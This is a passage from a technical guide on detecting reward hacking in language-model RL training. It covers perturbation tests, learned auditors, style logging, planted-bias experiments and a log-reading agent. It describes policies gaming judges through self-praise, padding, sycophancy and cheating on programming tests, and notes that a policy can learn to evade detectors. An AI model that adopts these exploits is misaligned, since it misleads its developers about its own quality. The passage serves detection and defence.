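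Even a reliable outlier test can flag an unusually good response, because it measures only how far a response lies from what the starting policy wrote. The test can also miss an exploit that changes only one feature. Suppose a response is 5 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and typical in the other 127. Its D² is about 127 + 25 = 152, below the threshold of 168. The test would not flag the response until it was about 6.4 standard deviations away in that direction. A developer who suspects a particular feature should therefore measure it directly.

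### Editing responses and rescoring them

A perturbation test, or evaluator stress test, changes something about a response that should not affect its quality and has the judge score it again. If the score drops, the judge was rewarding the feature that the edit removed. For an edit e, the average drop over n responses is

S_e(t) = (1/n) · sum over i of [r(y_i) − r(e(y_i))]

where y_i is the response to prompt i at step t and r is the judge's score.

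The biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted in their experiments can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to any response that praises itself, and the edit deletes the praise. If 4% of responses contain self-praise at step 0, the edit lowers the average reward by 0.02. If 80% contain it at step 300, the drop is 0.40. The judge is the same at both steps, so the increase comes entirely from the policy's greater use of self-praise. If the average reward has risen by 0.50 since step 0, self-praise accounts for 0.38 of that, or 76%. Few other signals estimate so directly how much of a reward gain reflects no real improvement.

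Harmful edits test whether a grader lowers its score when an answer gets worse. *RubricRobustness*, a tool for testing automatic graders that use rubrics, takes answers that a grader has scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* included edits of this kind and found, before training began, that the policy would have an incentive to add items.

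| Edit | What should happen to the score | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the response | Almost nothing | Large changes in either direction |
| Remove headings and bullets | Little change | A large drop |
| Delete self-praise | No change or a slight rise | A drop |
| Reverse a key statement | A large drop | Little change |
| Delete the main advice | A large drop | Little change |
| Add irrelevant text | A slight drop | A rise |

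The edits need checking. A language model that rewrites a response may also correct a mistake or leave out a fact, and the judge may score the new text lower because its style is less familiar. Comparing the rewrite with a paraphrase controls for the change of style. If a paraphrase lowers the score by 0.05 on average and a rewrite without self-praise lowers it by 0.40, self-praise probably accounts for only about 0.35 of the drop. A person should also compare a few dozen originals with their edited versions. Scripts that strip out headings or bullet symbols avoid most of these problems because they don't change the words.

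With 300 responses and six edits, the test takes 1,800 extra judge calls and up to 1,800 rewrites at each checkpoint. A smaller sample is usually enough, because the test compares each response with its own edited copy, which cancels the differences between prompts. If the drop has a standard deviation of 0.3 across responses, 100 responses give a standard error of 0.03.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) reported that 78.4% of their system's flags were correct and that it caught 81.7% of exploits in 2,156 expert-labeled episodes. A later version of the paper is titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, so these figures are easy to misread as error rates for stress tests. They are poor evidence of how well perturbation tests would work on a language model's responses, because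 the system combined six detectors for video games, grid worlds and simulated robots, and none of the six edits a response and scores it again. Two of the detectors also need the equivalent of gold scores, because they compare the reward with the true objective.

The main weakness of a perturbation test is that it examines only the features the developer thought of. Reading outliers, or responses on which an ensemble disagrees, can suggest other edits to try. Length is difficult to test because cutting a response usually removes some content, so a lower score may be deserved. Harmless edits also can't expose a false claim. If a policy writes that 5, 8 and 28 add up to 31, a paraphrase will keep the mistake and probably get the same score. Changing a correct total to a wrong one would show whether the judge checks sums.

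### The policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a detector they call the *self-internalization gap*, which measures how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric. The detector uses neither the judge nor the reference panel.

During training, the policy sees only the user's prompt. To compute the gap, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then had the policy compute the average log-probability per token of each response o, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without:

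Δ(t) = average over all 3,000 responses of [ℓ_without(o) − ℓ_with(o)]

The gap is normally negative because the policy generated these responses with the rubric in its context, and they are usually less probable without it. For example, if the average log-probability per token is −0.60 with the rubric and −0.85 without it, the gap is −0.25, which means that removing the rubric makes each token about 78% as probable on a geometric average. The size of the gap estimates the length-adjusted KL divergence between the policy's response distributions with and without the rubric.

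If training teaches the policy to do what the rubric asks, its ordinary responses should become more like those it writes when shown the rubric, and the gap should move toward zero. If training instead teaches it to exploit the judge's mistakes, the gap need not keep closing, and the policy may even move away from responses that follow the rubric. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only whether the gap and the panel's score moved together.

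The gap closely tracked the panel's score in all four main runs, which paired medical and science prompts with a weak and a strong judge. The correlation within each run was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in mid-training and then leveled off or widened again. With the strong judge, it kept narrowing until the final checkpoint. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Nothing in the training reward indicated that the weak-judge policies had stopped improving.

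The correlations are limited evidence, because any two quantities that rise during a run will be correlated. A score that rises quickly and then levels off, covering 86% of the distance to its limit, has a correlation of 0.97 with the step number. The peaks are better evidence, but only the two weak-judge runs peaked in mid-training. These runs lasted about 475 steps with an evaluation every 25, so a checkpoint picked at random would be within 100 steps of a mid-training peak nearly half the time. Each run used a single training seed. The result is promising enough to justify plotting the gap, but four runs are too few to base a stopping rule on.

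A peak can also be identified only after it has passed. A developer who waits for two lower readings in a row will detect the gap's peak 50 steps late, and that peak could come 100 steps after the peak in the panel's score. In the worst case consistent with these results, training would continue for 150 steps after the panel's score had started to fall.

The gap requires no judge calls, whereas the exploitation rate needs three for each criterion of each prompt at every checkpoint. But the policy would have to generate 3,000 responses per checkpoint and then process them again without the rubric. At about 1,500 tokens each, which is typical of the long medical answers late in the strong-judge run, the responses would total about 4.5 million tokens. Using fewer samples per prompt would reduce the computation but make the curve noisier.

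The gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to tell whether the rubric is wrong. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap improved until the end, but judges who did not see the rubric mostly preferred the starting policy's answers. A developer who relied on the gap would have kept training. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a reward model trained on preferences, which has no rubric to put in the policy's instructions.

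Repetitive text can make the gap look better than it should. Suppose the gap is −0.20 and the policy starts adding a standard disclaimer that is equally probable with and without the rubric. If the disclaimer makes up half the tokens, the gap shrinks to −0.10 even though the rest of the response has not improved. In the extreme case, a policy that ignores its instructions and always writes the same thing has a gap of zero. To catch this, one can check that the rubric still changes what the policy writes, for instance by having the training judge score a sample of responses written with and without it.

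### Auditors trained on examples of exploitation

An outlier test has no examples of exploitation to learn from. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) generated examples by training one model to exploit a reward model, and trained another, the *auditor*, to recognize them. The auditor is a small neural network with 25 to 50 million parameters. It takes the 4,096 numbers that the reward model computes just before the score and outputs the probability that a response is genuinely good.

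The genuine examples are human-preferred responses from the preference data, which the researchers checked against a separate measure of quality for each task. The exploits come from a second policy, the *hacker*, that trains against the frozen reward model. The hacker gets a higher reward when the reward model gives a high score and when the auditor rates the response as genuine, so it searches for exploits that the auditor still misses. A KL penalty keeps its text plausible. The hacker usually gets about five updates for each update of the auditor, and a store of up to 1,000 past exploits keeps the auditor from forgetting old ones.

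Some of the hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, and labeling them all as exploits would mislead the auditor. The researchers therefore selected examples with this score:

S = (1 − C) · G

G, the hacker's excess reward, is the amount by which the hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. G is zero if the hacker's response scores lower than the preferred one. C is the cosine of the angle between two vectors in the reward model's representation, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the hacker's. If C is close to 1, the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred response does.

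Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred response 2 and the hacker's response 4. Then G = (4 − 2)/1 = 2. If C = 0.9, the hacker's response is probably just a better answer of the same kind, and S is 0.2. If C = 0.1, the response earned its reward in some other way, and S is 1.8.

Beigi and colleagues tested the auditor on three kinds of exploit: agreeing with users who are wrong, padding answers, and gaming the tests in programming tasks. They collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave the genuine responses an average score of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34. The auditor gave the genuine responses 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. This suggests that a reward model's internal state can contain evidence of exploitation that its score doesn't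 reflect.

As ordinary policies trained, a growing share of their responses had high rewards but pointed away from the direction of human preference. This share eventually reached 26% in the sycophancy runs, 40% in the padding runs and 42% in the programming runs. Its growth is more useful for monitoring than the classification of any single response.

A detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine response. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The auditor's AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for padding and 0.84 for gaming tests. Using the direction of human preference alone gave an average AUC of only 0.64, so the auditor must have learned something more. The auditor still averaged 0.79 when the researchers tested it on genuine responses chosen to point away from that direction and exploits chosen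 to point along it.

The paper also reports much lower error rates that don't fit these figures. For sycophancy, it gives a false-positive rate of 6.8% and a false-negative rate of 8.6%. A detector with those error rates must have an AUC of at least 0.932 × 0.914 = 0.85, but the reported value is 0.82. For padding, the minimum would be 0.89, but the reported value is 0.79. The two sets of figures can't come from the same test, so the AUCs are safer to rely on.

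Another reason for caution is that the genuine examples come from the preference data and the exploits from the hacker policy. The researchers used the same distribution of prompts for both groups, but an auditor could still do fairly well by recognizing the hacker's style. When they labeled all the hacker's outputs as exploits, without any filtering, the average AUC was still 0.74. A monitor has to separate good responses from exploits generated by the same policy at the same checkpoint, which may be considerably harder.

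Auditors generalized to some new exploits but not to others. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected padding, and those trained on padding detected sycophancy, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77, nearly as well as auditors trained on the exploit being tested. When either the training or the test examples came from programming, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, which is little better than guessing. Exploitation spread between tasks more readily than detection did. Training a hacker only on programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. A developer who trains a policy on several kinds of task should therefore have examples of exploitation from each, and should not assume that an exploit found in one will stay there.

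Even a good auditor produces many false flags when exploitation is rare. Suppose it wrongly flags 7% of genuine responses and misses 9% of exploits. If 15 of 300 responses are exploits, it will flag about 14 of them along with 20 genuine responses. The flagged share is then about 11%, compared with 7% when there is no exploitation. The developer can correct for these errors:

Estimated share of exploits = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

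In this example, the correction gives (0.112 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07 − 0.09) = 5%, the true share. It works only if the error rates hold for the current policy, so the developer needs to measure them on labeled responses from several checkpoints.

Training took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs. Running the auditor afterwards adds little computation, because the reward model has already computed its input. But the auditor needs access to the reward model's internal representations, so it can't be used with a judge available only through a commercial API. The reward model must also stay frozen, since retraining it changes the representation the auditor was trained on. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss exploits that align with human preference or that come from faults in the preference data. The padded list that an entire ensemble overrates could easily be one of these.

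Beigi and colleagues used the auditor to reduce the reward of suspicious responses, so the policy can earn more reward by avoiding detection. Keeping the auditor out of the reward removes that incentive, but the auditor may still become less reliable. In preliminary experiments, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training a model against a language model monitor sometimes made a separate deception detector less accurate, and the reverse also happened. A developer should therefore recheck an auditor's error rates during a run, even if the policy has never trained against it.

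## Length, style and the shape of the reward curve

Most of the checks so far need extra responses, extra judge calls or a second model, so a developer can run them only occasionally. The training log is available at every step. The policy has already written its responses and the judge has already scored them, so counting words, headings and repeated phrases takes almost no extra compute.

### What to log

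Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation lists the measurements that this widely used training tool records automatically, including the average response length, the share of responses that hit the length limit, the mean and standard deviation of the reward, and the entropy. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Measuring style features requires a short script.

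| Signal | How to measure it | What deserves a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Average tokens per response; share cut off at the limit | Steady growth on the same kinds of prompt |
| Formatting | Headings, bullets and bold phrases per 100 words | One layout in nearly every response |
| Repeated phrases | Share of responses with each common five-word phrase | A phrase that goes from 1% to 20% |
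| Self-praise | Share of responses with a sentence praising the response | Any steady rise |
| Diversity | Entropy; share of distinct phrases among responses to one prompt | Nearly interchangeable responses |
| KL divergence | Average over tokens, against the starting policy | A sudden spike |
| Reward mean | Average score at each step | A jump, or a long climb without a rise in the gold score |
| Reward spread | Standard deviation within each prompt's group, averaged over prompts | A long decline |

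Two of the tool's defaults can mislead. It records KL divergence only if the KL penalty is on, and the penalty is off by default, so many runs have no KL curve. It also computes the reward standard deviation over the whole batch, which mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. If responses to half the prompts always score 0.2 and responses to the other half always score 0.8, the batch has a standard deviation of 0.3, but every response to a given prompt scores the same, so the policy learns nothing. The developer has to compute the spread for each prompt separately.

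### Splitting a reward gain by length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed how much of a reward gain can come from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies against reward models, grouped the responses into 20-token length bands, and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions with human preference labels, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bands. The within-band gain was 27% of the total gain on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions.

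To do the same split, let p be the share of starting responses in a band and r their average reward, and let q and s be the same quantities for the current policy. Then

Gain from length = sum over bands of (q − p) · (r + s)/2

Gain within bands = sum over bands of (s − r) · (p + q)/2

The two parts add up to exactly the whole gain. Here is an invented example with three wide bands:

| Band | Share at step 0 | Reward at step 0 | Share at step 300 | Reward at step 300 |
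|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 50% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.42 |
| 200–400 tokens | 40% | 0.55 | 40% | 0.58 |
| Over 400 tokens | 10% | 0.65 | 50% | 0.68 |

The average reward rises from 0.485 to 0.614, a gain of 0.129. The gain within length bands is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.027. The remaining 0.102, or 79%, comes from the shift toward longer responses.

Bands used in practice should be much narrower. If responses in the top band grow from 450 tokens to 900, the split counts any resulting gain as unrelated to length. But with narrow bands, the old and new responses may hardly overlap in length after long training. This happened on WebGPT, so Singhal and colleagues repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong, which held the average to 120 tokens. The within-band gain was still only 15% of the total. If a second run isn't practical, drawing many more responses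 from the starting policy could provide enough long ones to compare.

Fitting a straight line to reward against length is simple but can misestimate the effect of length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a flexible curve in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. The curve rose steeply for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and sometimes sloped slightly downward at the end. A line that fits the short responses would therefore overestimate how much of the reward gain among long ones comes from length.

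Some of the reward gained from length may be deserved. A policy can also gain undeserved reward within a length band by replacing a useful sentence with a flattering one of the same length. It helps to split the gold scores the same way, because if the long bands score much higher than the short ones with the judge but no higher with the gold evaluator, the judge is probably overrating length.

Length alone can be an effective reward. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. Simulated human raters preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model. The raters' preference for long answers can't fully explain this result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave longer answers than the length-trained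 policy did (141 tokens against 118), but those answers won only 48% of comparisons.

A more recent result suggests that growing response length is worth watching but isn't enough to establish that a policy is exploiting its reward model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a reward model. The policy's average response on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. When the researchers scaled down the reward for responses that were long compared with others to the same prompt, the policy scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the extra length wasn't needed for the higher score.

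Ordinary training of a 4-billion-parameter policy raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score from 66.6 to 85.8 while response length doubled. On Alpaca-Eval, length nearly tripled and the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. A developer who saw only the Arena-Hard-Auto results would have had no reason to worry about the longer responses.

Responses can also grow longer without any bias in the judge. The original GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A bad response with an advantage of −1 then gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and 0.001 if it has 1,000, so the update discourages long bad responses less. Hugging Face documents this bias and offers loss formulas that reduce or remove it. Comparing lengths within each prompt's group can help distinguish the two causes, since longer responses will tend to score higher if the judge favors length, while low-scoring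 responses should grow the most if the loss is responsible.

### Finding a habit that earns reward

The same within-group comparison works for any feature a script can recognize. For each prompt, it subtracts the average reward of the responses without the feature from the average reward of those with it, then averages these differences over prompts. This cancels out the difficulty of the prompt. If a phrase is becoming more common and responses containing it score higher, it is a good candidate for an exploit, though it may just occur in better answers. Deleting the phrase and rescoring the responses, as in a perturbation test, would show whether the judge is rewarding the phrase itself.

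OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that later models mentioned goblins and other creatures even more. No training metric had spiked. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared responses to the same tasks during training, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with creature words.

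The habit also spread to prompts where that reward did not apply, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. So it makes sense to measure style on ordinary prompts too, even when the suspect reward covers only a special set.

The comparison needs groups that contain responses both with and without the feature, so its timing matters. With eight independent responses per prompt, about 34% of groups will be mixed when the feature appears in either 5% or 95% of responses, but only 8% will be mixed when it appears in 99%. Once every response has the feature, a developer can no longer use the current step to measure how it affects the judge's scores, so it is useful to keep the early responses and their scores.

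Lists of suspicious features are always incomplete. In one run described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to score responses highly if they contained apologies, which few developers would have thought to count. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares chasing such artifacts one at a time to whack-a-mole. Ranking all common phrases by how much their frequency has grown since step 0 partly solves this problem. It can reveal new habits, such as apologizing or mentioning goblins, that nobody had listed, but it won't find a false claim that the policy words differently each time.

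### Sudden jumps

A jump in the reward can have at least four causes that look the same on the reward curve. The policy may have discovered an exploit or learned a real skill. The prompts may have become easier, perhaps because the run reached a different part of the dataset. Or someone may have introduced a bug when changing the scoring code.

To separate them, an experimenter can have the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it answer the same held-out prompts, then score all the answers with both the gold evaluator and a single version of the judge. Rescoring some stored responses from before the jump also shows whether the judge still gives them their old scores.

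| Cause | Stored responses, rescored | Judge's scores on the same prompts | Gold scores on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scoring bug | Change | Little difference between checkpoints | Little difference |
| Easier prompts | Stay the same | Little difference | Little difference |
| Discovered exploit | Stay the same | Jump | Flat or falling |
| Real skill | Stay the same | Jump | Rising |

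Suppose the training reward rises from 0.52 to 0.66 between steps 200 and 210. The stored responses from step 200 still score 0.52, so the scoring hasn't changed. On a fixed set of 300 prompts, the judge's score rises from 0.50 to 0.61 between the two checkpoints, so most of the jump comes from the policy, and a little may come from easier training prompts. The gold score on those prompts goes from 0.48 to 0.47, so an exploit is the most likely explanation. Reading the twenty responses whose scores rose most should show what it is.

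The table leaves out two cases. A jump can combine a real skill with an exploit, in which case both scores rise but the judge's rises more. A jump can also come from a bug that has been in the scoring code since the start, which won't change the old scores. For example, if a parser has always given full marks to a certain malformed answer, the jump comes when the policy starts writing such answers, and it is still an exploit even though the fault is in the parser rather than the judge.

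A reassuring check before the jump doesn't rule out an exploit either. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small models trained on programming problems in a setting that let them tamper with the tests. For about ten steps they tried to cheat and failed. They then mostly solved the problems honestly until around step 25, when they found a way to cheat that worked and dominated the rest of training. The same three phases appeared with all five random seeds for both models. A developer who read responses at step 20 would have concluded that the policy had given up cheating. Exploits of a learned judge may develop less abruptly than these exploits of automatic tests.

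### Slow climbs

Many exploits spread too gradually to produce a jump in reward. Suppose self-praise adds 0.5 to a response's reward, and the share of responses containing it follows a logistic curve that takes 460 steps to go from 1% to 99%. At the steepest point, the average reward rises by 0.0025 per step. If the average varies by 0.02 from batch to batch, no single step will look unusual. Over the middle 100 steps, the average reward rises by 0.23, which is easy to see but looks just like successful training.

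Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In the self-praise example, the share of responses containing self-praise is much more informative than the average reward because it rises from almost none to almost all. Even then, a statistical rule that adds up small changes over many steps will work better than a limit on the change in any one step.

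### When the scores stop differing

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the spread of rewards within each group of responses shows how much there is left to learn. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the documentation for a tool that trains image generators, describes both the average spread and the share of groups whose spread is exactly zero. The average spread usually falls first. It is also the better choice for a reward model that gives decimal scores, since different responses almost never tie.

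As an exploit becomes more common, the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt rises and then falls. If a share x of the responses have a feature that earns a bonus of 0.5, the bonus contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 · √(x(1 − x)). This is 0.10 when x is 4%, 0.25 when x is 50%, and zero when every response has the feature. If the other differences between responses have a standard deviation of 0.20, the total rises from 0.20 to 0.32 and then returns to 0.20. By the time the spread looks normal again, nearly every response has the feature. Training then doesn't push the policy to drop the feature, because a response without it would score below the rest of its group.

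The spread may fall well below its starting level because all the responses are good, because the policy now writes nearly the same response each time, or because the judge has reached the top of its scale and no longer distinguishes good responses from better ones. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this last problem with fixed judges. Entropy helps to identify a loss of variety. In Verma's runs, it fell from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as the responses in a group became identical. If the responses still differ, the gold evaluator can grade a few whole groups. If the gold scores vary within a group but the judge's scores don't, that suggests a problem with the judge.

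A small spread in scores also gives the judge's minor errors more influence. GRPO divides each response's advantage by the group's standard deviation, so when scores differ by only 0.01, that difference can affect the update as much as a difference of 0.3 did earlier, even if it is meaningless. A policy that has no real improvements left to make may then start to learn the judge's quirks.

Verma reports that signals such as entropy and reward spread usually gave 30 to 100 steps of warning before a run visibly failed, and suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. Those runs used rewards that a program could check, and the warnings were mostly of collapse. There is no good reason to expect the same warning before a policy exploits a learned reward model, which can happen while entropy and reward spread look healthy.

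### Why KL divergence is a poor alarm by itself

An exploit may raise the reward with very little change in the policy, so KL divergence can stay low. Suppose the starting policy ends 1% of its responses with a line of self-praise and the current policy always does, with no other difference between them. The KL divergence for a whole response is log(1/0.01) = 4.6, or about 0.009 per token over 500 tokens. Verma suggests a maximum of around 0.5 as a starting point. If that limit applies to the average per token, the exploit reaches less than 2% of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a policy can also adopt a flattering tone with little effect on the overall divergence.

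A large KL divergence alone doesn't show that a run has gone wrong and should be stopped. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes policies trained without a KL penalty. They moved far from their starting point both with an ordinary reward model and with one designed to underestimate rewards rather than overestimate them. The policy trained with the ordinary model did badly, but the one trained with the pessimistic model did well against human-written responses.

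The normal range also depends on the training method. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does, and that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. KL divergence is therefore worth tracking to catch such failures and to compare a run with earlier ones that used the same recipe. A developer whose training tool doesn't record it can estimate it from a sample of responses. The estimate is the average of u − 1 − log u over the tokens, where u is the starting policy's probability for a token divided by the current policy's. For example, if a token's probability has doubled, u is 0.5 and the token contributes 0.19.

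### Planted biases and when they took over

In an ordinary run, nobody knows when exploitation began, so there is no way to measure how early signals like these could show it. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the environment with planted biases, to solve this problem. The policy receives only the total score, but the researchers can separate the clean score from the 0.5 bonus for the planted feature.

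Each of the eight runs trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on either instruction-following or medical prompts, with a bonus for one of four features: certain words, a rigid three-part format, blessing phrases, or self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six runs. It did not learn to use blessing phrases in instruction-following or the three-part format in medical answers, probably because it so rarely wrote either by chance.

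Onset requires two conditions to hold at the same step, both measured as averages over five steps. The average gap between the biased and clean scores must reach a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12, and among responses that score 0.99 or more, the share with the feature must reach a threshold between 15% and 30%. Each bonus is 0.5, so a gap of 0.08 means 16% of all responses earned the bonus.

The table shows the onset for each run and the range across the twelve combinations of thresholds.

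| Run | Onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases, medical | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Certain words, medical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format, instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature was more common in good responses, those with a clean score above 0.5, than in the others during the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a good response has the feature, divided by the odds for the other responses. A ratio of 1 means no association. If 10% of good responses and 17% of the others contain self-praise, the ratio is about 0.54.

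Exploitation generally began earlier when the feature was more common in good answers. The rank correlation between the odds ratio and the onset is −0.83, although with six runs, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The proposed explanation, which is sensible, is that training makes good answers and the features that usually accompany them more likely, so the policy soon writes the feature often enough to discover the bonus. If a feature appears mostly in poor answers, their lower clean scores make the policy less likely to write it at first.

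The follow-up experiments support this less well than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than the medical run's chosen words but a much later onset (step 316 against 133 at 0.3, and 262 against 70 at 1.0), which is the opposite of the expected order. The odds ratio may still help to decide which features to watch, but it can't predict when exploitation will start.

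After exploitation began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in all but one run. In the medical run with certain words, it rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. A developer who collected gold scores every 25 steps could have missed that whole rise between two evaluations, which is a strong reason to count phrases at every step.

The exception was the three-part format, which took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected this pace. The format seems to have been hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the policy produced this format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. An exploit that the policy can already carry out on request therefore deserves more frequent checks than one it would have to learn.

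Training with the self-praise bias lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the clean judge raised it to 47.4. But a general benchmark with a model judge could hide the harm from this exploitation. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise on instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained with the clean judge.

*SimHack* (2026) instead defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. For a fast exploit, this step comes soon after CHERRL's onset, but for an exploit like the three-part format it could come hundreds of steps later or never. *SimHack* also finds that several parts of the training recipe affect the onset, so the initial policy isn't enough to predict it. The onset steps in CHERRL therefore don't predict when another run will start exploiting its reward.

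### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches a training log for exploits. It has access to the step number, prompt, response, total score and rubric, but not the clean score, the bonus or the name of the bias. It can read responses from any step, run statistical checks, write analysis code and keep a list of hypotheses.

In its successful searches, the agent works roughly like this:

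1. It samples responses from early, middle and late in the run and looks for something that has changed.
2. It proposes a shortcut, such as a closing phrase that has become common.
3. It measures how often the shortcut appears at a range of steps, and whether it goes with high scores.
4. It narrows the search to the steps where the shortcut began to spread, and reports an onset with its evidence.

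In one run, the judge rewarded words related to "empower". Without being told this, the agent noticed that the words were becoming more common, found that they were increasingly associated with high scores, and traced them back to when they began to increase. Comparing responses over time makes the method useful for finding shortcuts that no one has listed, because a single response containing "empower" looks normal.

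The agent located an onset in all six exploited runs. Its better version was within 16 steps of the reference in five of them. In the sixth, the slow three-part format, it was 82 steps late but still within the range given by the different thresholds. General-purpose coding agents also found exploitation in all six runs but dated it less accurately. One of them used the same underlying model as the specialized agent's better version, and its errors totaled 198 steps, compared with 120 for the specialized agent, so the search procedure seems to help.

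Two simpler monitors each missed three of the six runs. They read three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Showing one of them the reward as well did not reduce the misses. This supports the idea that comparison over time matters, but the agent also used 1.7 million tokens per run, while the monitors used about 0.1 million, so some of its advantage may come from reading more. The extra reading costs only about five cents per run, which is little reason to avoid using the agent.

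The agent can miss the start of an exploit if it searches too little. In an early trial with a different model, it compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116. It correctly recognized the exploit but mistook the step where the exploit was obvious for the step where it started. The finished agent made similar errors when limited to a small number of tool calls.

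The agent's explanations also need checking. It dated the shortcut in the blessing-phrase run to within seven steps but described it as padding with commentary. Someone who relied on that description to repair the judge could easily fix the wrong thing, so the quoted responses are more useful than the agent's description.

These results come from one policy with 4 billion parameters, and each run had one planted bias that left visible traces in the text. An ordinary judge has many weaknesses, and some, such as rewarding a plausible false claim, may leave no repeated phrase or format. The agent also searched complete logs instead of monitoring a live run.

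The researchers tested the agent only on the six runs with exploitation, which is the largest gap. They could have checked for false alarms on the two runs in which the policy never learned the bias, though two runs are too few to give a precise rate. Before relying on such an agent, a developer should run it on logs from several runs without exploitation and count how often it reports an exploit.

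## Turning noisy signals into an alarm

A gold score can dip at one checkpoint and recover at the next, and a style count can jump because of an odd batch of prompts. So the developer needs a rule for how large or persistent a change must be before it triggers an alarm. Factory engineers have faced the same problem since the 1930s, and most of the rules below come from the control charts they use to monitor production.

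### Setting a threshold

The best baseline is a set of earlier runs with the same recipe in which the gold score never fell. For each checkpoint t, the developer computes the signal's mean m(t) and standard deviation s(t) across those healthy runs, then standardizes the new run's reading:

x(t) = [signal(t) − m(t)] / s(t)

Suppose the gap between two scores averaged 0.20 at step 200 in healthy runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the gap at step 200 in the new run is 0.30, it is two standard deviations above that average, so x = 2. The comparison has to use the same step because many signals, such as response length, also drift in healthy runs.

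A common limit is three standard deviations from the mean. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) advises using percentiles of the baseline instead when the readings are far from normally distributed. One such reading is the share of responses containing a particular phrase, which stays near zero in most healthy runs and occasionally spikes.

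They also warn that getting close to the intended false-alarm rate usually takes an impractically large baseline. If the mean and standard deviation were known, 0.13% of healthy readings would exceed the upper three-sigma limit. If the developer estimates both from only five readings, about 2.6% will exceed it, roughly 19 times as many.

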